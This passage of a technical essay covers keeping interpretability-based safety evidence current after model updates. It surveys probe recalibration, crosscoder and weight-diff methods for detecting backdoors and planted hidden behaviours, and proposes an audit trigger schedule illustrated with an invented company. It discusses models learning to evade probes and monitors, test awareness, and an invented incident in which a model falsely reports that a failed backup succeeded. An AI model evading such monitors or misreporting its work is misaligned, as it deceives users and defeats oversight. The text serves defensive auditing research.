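The estimated rate uses only the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores on stored harmless prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold *T* is

*1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)*

Suppose the January scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Northgate sets the threshold at 2.33, for a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the July scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, the estimated false-alarm rate rises to 4.8%, and the check raises an alarm. Northgate could also count the stored prompts over the threshold directly, which doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

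A statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores caught more of the damage but was less useful, because it cleared only 54% of the undamaged combinations. Almost every update changes the scores, so a trigger has to respond to changes that affect the tool's verdicts.

If the threshold has moved, Northgate can recalibrate it using the stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim restored the intended false-alarm rate this way in all nine comparisons from the first part of their study. Recalibrating doesn't guarantee that the probe still detects every kind of harm. For example, an update could make the probe miss requests about poisons without affecting its scores on harmless prompts.

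A check set also can't show why a probe has become worse. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks. With a new probe fitted at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. But the comparison can't distinguish a change in how the model stored the information from a loss of the information itself. Northgate would have to refit its probe after an alarm to find out how much of the loss it could recover.

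### How a crosscoder compares two models

Model diffing can reveal changes that nobody thought to label. One method uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for two models. Northgate could train one on its January and July models in four steps:

1. It runs the same text through both models and records a pair of activations, *h₁* and *h₂*, at each position.
2. The crosscoder converts the pair into one short list of active features, *z*.
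3. It reconstructs both activations from this list, as *D₁z* and *D₂z*. Each feature therefore has one vector in the January dictionary and another in the July dictionary.
4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to make both reconstructions as accurate as possible.

After training, Northgate compares the lengths of each feature's two vectors, *d₁* and *d₂*:

*R = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)*

A value near 0.5 means the feature helps reconstruct both models. A value near 1 means it is almost exclusive to the July model, so it might represent something new. Northgate would then read the passages that activate the feature most and test how strengthening or weakening it affects the model's answers.

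A crosscoder's training objective makes new features hard to find, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other's reconstruction. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The models can have different architectures, so a developer could use this method even after switching to a new base model.

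Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled. In both Qwen models, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda, and weakening it made the models' answers less censored. In Llama, they also found a feature for American exceptionalism.

Earlier research had pointed to political differences, but a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright was unexpected. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Researchers can't discover unexpected features like this with a fixed set of checks.

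However, most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In a test on artificial data, the new version found more true differences than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives. The results also depended on the random seed. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, while some narrower political features appeared in only two or three. If a crosscoder finds a feature in the July model but not in the January model, the feature may therefore be new, or the crosscoder may have missed it in the January model.

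*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that apparent differences between models can come partly from how researchers train the dictionary. New text can also produce apparent differences. Barez and colleagues describe retraining a dictionary in stages, introducing the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model separately. This helps show which features changed because of the model and which because of the text.

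### Finding a small change after fine-tuning

Jiralerspong and Bricken's method worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a developer needs most often. Narrow fine-tuning may change only a few directions in the activations. These contribute little to the total reconstruction error, so a crosscoder can keep that error low without representing them.

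Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by also training the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations. The additional error term is

*‖(h₂ − h₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z′‖²*

Here *z′* excludes the features that the crosscoder reserves for what the models share. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both sets of answers through both models, which made the effects of fine-tuning more prominent in the data. They used about 200 million tokens in total.

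The method ranks features by *R*, and Kassem and colleagues examined the top three. They tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to believe false facts, hide a secret word, give harmful advice or prefer cats. In all ten, strengthening or weakening at least one of the top features affected the planted behaviour. The best older crosscoder produced such a feature for six.

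They also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every feature had an *R* between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't detect a difference where there was none.

The result is promising, but ten models are a small sample. A method that works on 75% of models would still succeed on all ten about 6% of the time. The effect was also weak for the model that had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers. Changing the feature had inconsistent effects on answers to general questions and worked better when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

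By default, the crosscoder's training data included text from the fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out didn't substantially change the results. A developer would have this text, but an outside auditor might not.

### Comparing the models' predictions

Diff Mining needs much less compute because it doesn't train a dictionary. It compares outputs rather than internals, but it uses the scores a model gives to every possible next token, including those it would almost never write. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recommends running both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and comparing these scores at the first 30 positions. The software records the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

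If Northgate had accidentally trained its model to promote a brand of printer, the brand name might rise in the rankings even on text about football. The output is a list of words, so a person or another AI model has to work out what the words have in common.

Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining and an established method based on activation differences on models trained to believe false facts about baking. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, even when they mixed in twice as much ordinary text as baking text. They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then to conceal them. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" appeared because the model had learned to favour recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong.

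A word can show what a change is about without showing how the model behaves. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, ranked fifth, but an auditor couldn't tell from this that the model had learned a bias against a particular feature of Kotlin code. The ranking also depends on the text used. Words for colours ranked at the top only with text in other languages, because one bias concerned colours in Spanish answers. The two models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so the method may not work after a switch to a new base model.

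The search found no clear sign of many of the 52 biases, so Northgate couldn't treat an unremarkable list as proof that nothing had changed. It could still use the list to decide what to investigate first.

### Scoring the weight update

An auditor can also examine a change in the weights without running the model. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present TRACE, which estimates how much an update resembles training on harmful answers. They fine-tuned copies of a base model on harmful answers, refusals or ordinary tasks, then averaged the resulting weight changes into a harmful reference, *μ_H*, and a harmless one, *μ_N*.

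To assess an unknown update, the software subtracts the base model's weights from the new ones and finds the combination of references that fits the difference best:

*ΔW ≈ a·μ_H + b·μ_N*

Neither *a* nor *b* can be negative. The score is *a / (a + b)*, so a higher score means the update looks more like harmful training.

On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, TRACE distinguished updates whose training data was 5% harmful from harmless updates with an average AUC of 0.995. When only 1% of the data was harmful, the AUC was 0.718. The method also worked on Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. It gave lower scores to models that had learned to refuse the same harmful prompts, so it wasn't simply detecting those prompts in the training data.

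TRACE did much worse on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Its AUC was 0.232, so it usually rated the models with backdoors as safer than the clean ones. After Bao and colleagues added references from models with the same kind of backdoor, the AUC rose to 0.721. The original references were useless here because they didn't represent this kind of training.

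The test updates all used supervised fine-tuning, and most used very small training sets, often just 100 examples, so Northgate would need separate evidence before using TRACE on a long reinforcement learning run. Different training settings also shifted the scores without changing their order much, so an alarm level that worked for one training procedure might not work for another.

### Distinguishing a dangerous change from an ordinary one

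*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best method used the J++ lens to translate the main directions of the weight change into words. Its top ten words included one related to the hidden behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. But Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, which a real auditor would not. No method worked in every case, and training designed to evade one kind of comparison could hide a backdoor from that comparison.

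They trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the secret cues, but with normal answers. A method for finding the cue ranked it just as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, because it detected that the cue was in the training data, whether or not the model had learned to misbehave. An auditor who compared a suspicious model only with its base model could have reported a backdoor that didn't exist.

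This is a serious problem for an automatic trigger, because every real update changes something. Northgate therefore needs to know how ordinary updates score, which the test on identical models can't show. It could run the same comparison on 20 past updates that later audits found harmless and raise an alarm if a new update scored higher than all of them. A harmless new update similar to those 20 would set off the alarm about once in 21 times.

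Diffing's usefulness is less clear after months of reinforcement learning, which might change how a model writes code, uses tools, refuses requests and reasons. It might find hundreds of real differences, with the dangerous one far down the list. Most of the evidence comes from small amounts of training, dominated by a behaviour that researchers planted. The comparisons between different architectures are an important exception, but they also produced many features without a clear meaning.

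The detector can also become outdated. A crosscoder trained on Northgate's January and July models has no features for something that first appears in October. To check that a detector still works, Northgate could fine-tune a copy of each new model to have a known, harmless quirk, such as a preference for cats, and see whether the detector finds it. A failure would be a clear warning, although success would not prove the detector could find a subtler change.

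### What is cheap enough for every checkpoint

The methods differ greatly in how much work they require after each update.

| Method | Work at each checkpoint | Practical for every checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts | Run about 1,000 stored prompts | Yes |
| Re-score a labelled check set | Run 200 to 800 prompts and check that the labels still apply | Yes, if checking the labels is easy |
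| TRACE | Compare the weight change with stored references | Yes, for supervised fine-tuning from a base model with references |
| Diff Mining | Compare predictions at 30,000 positions and interpret the word list | Yes, if software does the first reading |
| Crosscoder | Train on 100 to 200 million tokens or activation pairs, then test the features | No, only for selected checkpoints |

Delta-Crosscoder uses more than 6,000 times as many tokens as Diff Mining compares positions, and someone still has to find out what the new features do. TRACE takes little compute only after a developer has built the references. Approaching the accuracy of the full set of references took at least four to eight training runs for each type of training. Northgate would have to repeat those runs for a new base model, but it could reuse the references for many updates to the old one.

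## A trigger schedule for interpretability audits

Some checks use few enough resources to run on every checkpoint, but a developer still has to decide which change calls for which check, when to repeat the full audit and what it may claim in the meantime. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment among the problems that still needed research. Three works from 2026 answer parts of that question.

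### Three proposals from 2026

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The six reviewers recommend that developers state and justify how long a safety case should hold, set measurable boundaries for its validity, and name triggers for re-evaluating it, such as model updates, capability jumps and changes in deployment.

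Google DeepMind's safety argument relied on the model being bad at stealth and at understanding its own situation. The reviewers worried that the company was working to improve these same abilities, because some of the skills behind them make a product more useful. They added that a test for stealth will stop working once a model is stealthy enough to defeat it.

Lee and colleagues propose a reusable argument, the "continuous-evolution pattern", that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the previous one on safety benchmarks, and that its safety indicators stayed within bounds set in advance.

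The comparison with the previous version has two weaknesses. First, it can miss a large drop when there are few test cases. If a probe at Northgate, the invented company, catches 45 of 50 deceptive answers before an update and 40 afterwards, the difference isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16), so the update would pass. Second, a series of small losses could also pass. A probe that starts at 95% and loses three points at each of five updates ends at 80%. The bounds set in advance are a better test because they don't change with each version.

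*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It proposes assessing things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's governance once or twice a year and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, while software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. A certificate would name the model version, safety configuration and deployment it covers, and a material change would automatically downgrade it pending review. But the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change has to be to count as material.

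None of these proposals sets out a schedule for interpretability evidence. The schedule below combines their ideas with the experiments on probes and interpreters, and with the register of evidence in Srivastava's *R-BED* (2026). The register lists the components each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each one is. A major model update invalidates evidence that depends critically on the model, but evidence with a peripheral dependency only needs a review. A claim that loses its evidence becomes "unresolved". Evidence awaiting a retest can support existing uses until a deadline, but it can't support new uses. Srivastava demonstrates the register on an invented customer-service agent and says nobody has validated it in practice.

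### What carries over from existing triggers

**Compute growth** transfers poorly from safety frameworks to interpretability audits. Light fine-tuning often broke probes despite using almost no compute, while one kind of probe kept working through more than a million further training steps. The stage of training may be a better guide than the amount of training. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent experiment in which updates to a post-trained model shifted a probe's alarm threshold less than updates to the base model did. Compute growth is still useful within a long training run, where it can determine when to save a checkpoint for a quick check.

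**Calendar time** has a narrower use for audits than for capability evaluations. If Northgate leaves a model unchanged from January to July, the same prompts produce essentially the same activations, but researchers learn more about the methods. A date is therefore a good reason to check for newly discovered flaws, but not to repeat the whole audit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that developers who update risk models only on a fixed schedule may update too rarely when things change quickly and waste effort when they don't.

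**Judged change** can work if staff base their judgement on a measurement of the audit tools themselves, such as a probe's detection rate at the threshold in use. Google DeepMind's rule is based on gains in capability, which provide little evidence about whether a probe still works. A large gain still matters, because a more capable model may be better at hiding what an audit is meant to find. After such a gain, the developer should retest its audit tools on behaviours planted in a copy of the new model.

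**Changes of use** also work well as a trigger for interpretability audits. A finding that a model showed no sign of a hidden goal covers only the kinds of input that researchers tried, and the developer knows in advance when it will add a new kind.

**Incidents** carry over even better to interpretability audits, because they give researchers a rare example of real misbehaviour that nobody planted. Northgate can run its tools on the activations from the incident to check whether the tools would have raised an alarm, but only if it has stored the activations or the exact weights and transcript needed to reproduce them.

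### Four triggers that capability rules lack

The first missing trigger is any change to the weights after the audited checkpoint. Duan recommends checking probes after every fine-tuning by default, and at least spot-checking them after quantization. How the developer installs the change shouldn't matter, because Duan found almost identical damage whether the LoRA weights stayed separate or were merged into the main network.

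A change of interpreter also needs its own trigger. DO-330, a standard for qualifying software tools in aviation, offers a precedent. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a relevant change invalidates a tool's qualification under DO-330 by default, unless the applicant shows that it still holds. Northgate could treat a new activation oracle the same way. It should also apply this trigger if the audited model has helped to write the auditing software. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

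Using an audit tool in training is another reason to repeat an audit, because the model may learn to get past the tool. In one experiment, a newly fitted probe still detected what the model had learned to hide from the old one. But Shire and Kim cite research in which a model that learned to edit its activations along the monitored direction could still evade probes refitted on its clean activations. They also cite evidence that, under reinforcement learning, probes that judge each token separately were highly vulnerable, while some that combine information across tokens were robust. A developer should therefore keep at least one tool of a different kind out of training.

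The last missing trigger is a published result showing that the method can be defeated. For example, Shire and Kim mention research showing that fine-tuning can teach a model to respond to a certain cue in the prompt by evading monitors it never encountered in training. If such a result appears in March, Northgate's January measurements are still correct, but they support weaker conclusions than Northgate thought. To notice this, the company has to record what each claim assumes, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends for risk models.

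### The schedule

Suppose Northgate's full audit of version 1.0 supports three claims:

- **Monitoring:** the deception probe misses about 5% of known deceptive answers and flags about 1% of harmless ones.
- **Test awareness:** the activation oracle found no sign that the model recognised the behavioural tests as tests.
- **Search:** researchers looked for hidden goals in chat and office tasks, using named tools, and found none.

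*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that developers should specify which changes invalidate a claim, which signals are sufficient warning, and how much they must then revalidate. The table specifies these for Northgate and adds deadlines.

| Change | Cheap check | Condition for a full audit | Deadline | Claims that lapse meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, same architecture | Re-score the probe and its threshold, repeat the oracle's questions and compare predictions with the audited version | A failure that staff can't repair, an unexplained difference, or the fourth update since the last full audit | Check before release; audit within 30 days | All three for the new version until it passes; search if an audit is due |
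| New base model or architecture | None is sufficient | Always | Before release | All three for the new model |
| Large gain in capability | Test the tools on planted behaviours in a copy of the new model | The tools miss behaviours they used to catch | Before release | Search |
| New interpreter, dictionary or audit prompt | Run the old and new tools on known cases and on the audited version | The new tool contradicts a claim, and repeating the affected tests doesn't restore it | 30 days | Any claim the new tool contradicts |
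| Audit tool used in training | Fit a new probe and compare it with the old one | Always, using a tool kept out of training | Before release | Every claim that relies on the tool |
| Published defeat of the method | Try the attack on a copy of the model | The attack works | 14 days for the attempt; 30 more for the audit | Claims that rely on the method, once the attack works or 14 days pass |
| New use or kind of input | Run the tools on samples of the new input | The use adds tools, memory or autonomy | Before the new use begins | All three, but only for the new use |
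| Incident or near miss | Run the tools on activations from the incident | The tools gave no warning | Check within 2 days; audit within 30 | Any claim the incident contradicts |
| Six months since the last full audit | Look for newly published flaws and repeat the tests on planted behaviours | A flaw affects a claim, or twelve months have passed | 30 days | None before the deadline; then any claim not renewed |

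The limits of four updates and 30 days are starting points. The experiments on probes don't show how many updates it takes to invalidate the findings of an open-ended investigation. If Northgate used the probe to monitor a long training run, it would also need to repeat the first check during the run, for example every week.

Northgate can't use a lapsed claim to justify a decision, but the lapse doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. The company can keep the previous version in service, rely on other evidence, add a safeguard such as human review, or withdraw the model from the affected use.

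Passing a low-effort check doesn't fully renew the search claim either. After an update, Northgate could say that researchers found no hidden goals in version 1.0 and that later checks found no new warning signs, but not that researchers had searched the new version.

### One year at Northgate

The next table applies the schedule to an invented year that begins with a full audit of version 1.0 on January 15. In that audit, the probe misses 10 of 200 known deceptive answers, and Northgate has set the alarm at 17 misses. The last column applies the "4x or six months" rule from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to the same audit. That rule requires no further testing until one of those limits is reached. By November, Northgate's updates have raised effective compute by only 60%.

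| Date | Event | Under the schedule | Under "4x or six months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Version 1.1 has a friendlier tone | 12 misses; passes | Nothing |
| March 25 | Version 1.2 removes personal information from answers | 31 misses; Northgate realigns the activations, leaving 11 | Nothing |
| May 6 | Northgate installs a new activation oracle | It finds test awareness in version 1.0; Northgate repeats the affected tests | Nothing |
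| June 10 | Version 1.3 is better at office tasks | 13 misses; passes | Nothing |
| July 15 | Six months have passed | Review of methods finds no relevant flaw | Full audit of version 1.3 |
| August 5 | Northgate distils version 1.3 into a smaller model, Mini | Full audit before release | Nothing |
| September 9 | Version 1.3 tells a customer that a failed backup succeeded | The probe gave no warning; full audit | Nothing automatic |
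| October 14 | Version 1.4 writes better code | 12 misses; passes | Nothing |
| November 25 | Version 1.5 makes fewer mistakes in other languages | 14 misses; passes | Nothing |

In March, the schedule delays the release of version 1.2 for a day while staff repair the probe. Under the other rule, the probe would miss three times as many deceptive answers as in January, and nobody would have to check it for 112 days.

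In May, the new oracle's output contradicts the test-awareness claim, although the model hasn't changed. The new oracle is more accurate than the old one on models with known behaviours, so Northgate withdraws the claim. It then repeats its behavioural tests while using a steering vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The model behaves much as before, so Northgate makes a weaker claim, that the model sometimes recognises tests but suppressing this awareness had little effect on its behaviour.

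The rules differ most for Mini. It is no more capable than version 1.3, so under "4x or six months" it wouldn't need a full audit until January 15, 163 days after its release. But it has half as many layers, and the old probe reads a layer that Mini doesn't have, so Mini would have no working probe unless someone noticed the problem.

The September incident contradicts the monitoring claim. Staff run the probe on the conversation and find that it scored well below the alarm threshold. In their audit, they find that the labelled examples included lies about facts but none about the model's own work. Northgate adds such examples and fits a new probe. Until the audit is finished, it has separate software confirm every backup. Under Anthropic's old policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered an assessment after the incident, but nothing required one.

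"4x or six months" does have one advantage in this example. It leads to a full audit of version 1.3 in July, two months before the incident, while the schedule has required only quick checks since January. That audit might have found the problem if researchers had thought to give the model a backup that failed.

The schedule also takes more work. Suppose a full audit takes 30 working days of staff time, each check or repair takes one day, the oracle upgrade takes ten and the July review takes five. The schedule then takes 81 days, 60 of them for two full audits, while the other rule takes 30. Without Mini and the incident, Northgate would have needed 19 days by the end of September, but version 1.4 would then have been the fourth update since January and required a full audit in October.

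Anthropic designed its rule for capability evaluations, so these gaps aren't failures at its original task. The example shows only which changes would trigger each rule, not how often real probes break.

### Objections

#### Audits are expensive, and deadlines lead to rushed work

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, even though the reviewers had little contact with the company. Audits on a tight schedule could also be rushed, as tests were under Anthropic's three-month deadlines.

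Northgate can avoid much of this work by repeating only what a change has affected. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends this for evaluations in general, with more retesting when the stakes are higher or the change is harder to understand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for autonomous robots. After a change, engineers sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use estimates of cost and safety importance to decide which evidence to renew first. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the design stage of their framework.

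Predictions can also help a developer decide what to recheck first. When Duan had time to recheck only 30% of the combinations of probe, model and update, using predictions to choose them caught as many as 38 percentage points more of the serious failures than simpler methods did. Northgate would still have to check the rest before relying on them.

The deadlines in the schedule also work differently from Anthropic's old ones. If an audit is late, the claim lapses, but staff don't have to declare the audit finished. Northgate can take another month if it can manage without the claim. Staff will still be under pressure when a release depends on the audit, but the schedule makes the consequence of a delay clear and gives them an alternative to a superficial audit.

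#### A developer could split a large update into small ones

Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model how small changes accumulate, and recommends that each organisation set a cumulative limit. Northgate has two limits: it compares every update with the last fully audited version, so small losses add up, and it requires a full audit at the fourth update, however small. Splitting an update would therefore bring the audit forward. Combining four updates into one would delay the audit, but the combined change would be easier to detect.

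The count works poorly for a company that changes its weights every day, because it would require a full audit every four days. Such a company could audit one version a month and run the lighter checks daily, but it could then make only a weaker search claim about the versions in between.

#### False alarms will teach staff to ignore the rule

This is a danger if Northgate has many tools. With 20 probes and five updates a year, it would run 100 checks a year. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, it should expect two or three false alarms a year even if every probe still works.

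Most of these would cost a day of investigation or repair. Before starting a full audit, Northgate could also test the probe on a second, independent set of 200 cases. The chance of two false alarms in a row is

*0.024² ≈ 0.06%*

With the second test, false alarms would lead to a full audit about once every 17 years on average. However, the two tests together would detect a doubling of the miss rate only 62% of the time, compared with 79% for one test. Northgate should therefore investigate after the first alarm and use the second test only to decide whether to run a full audit. Larger check sets would reduce the loss in detection.

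Staff also need enough time to respond. Srivastava treats an alert that nobody reviews as equivalent to no monitoring, and would escalate when there are more alerts than reviewers can handle. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against overreacting to changes.

#### The developer still decides what counts

The schedule requires less judgement than a rule about "material" gains, because whether the weights have changed is a matter of fact. Northgate could give its auditor a cryptographic hash of each version. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it would almost certainly change if even one weight did. The auditor could then confirm which version it had examined without publishing the weights.

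But an outside auditor first has to know there is a new version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeatedly tested models from five providers for bias. One model's pattern of effects changed within a year although its name stayed the same. No provider had to tell auditors about changes, and in the two cases where the researchers could check whether a provider had given the notice it promised, it hadn't. A schedule for outside audits therefore needs to require providers to notify the auditor before each update.

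Northgate would still choose the check set, decide whether a near miss counts and judge whether a difference is unexplained. An auditor could keep some of the test cases secret and examine a few updates at random, including ones that passed. Independent oversight could also help. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. Even with these measures, the developer would still make the initial decision about many triggers.

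#### Interpretability evidence is too weak for a schedule to matter

If interpretability evidence adds little to a safety case, keeping it up to date may also add little. A schedule could do harm, because regular audits with dates and signatures might make weak evidence look stronger than it is. This is a good objection to frequent open-ended searches. If Northgate's researchers find nothing five times with a tool that misses most planted behaviours, the repetition is not very reassuring.

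The objection is weaker for monitors, including the activation classifiers OpenAI already uses. Even an imperfect monitor needs regular checks if other safeguards depend on it.

Behavioural tests also leave a gap that interpretability might help to fill. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case point out that its tests couldn't distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware but doesn't act on it, and they criticise the company for not using interpretability to look for the difference. Today's interpretability tools may not be able to settle this question, and outdated results from them are even less useful.

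A developer can decide how much work to put into each piece of evidence by asking what it would do without that evidence. If Northgate would release the model under the same conditions whether or not the probe worked, it should remove the probe from the safety case and stop spending time on it. If it would respond to a failed probe by restricting the model or adding human review, the probe is important enough to check after every update.
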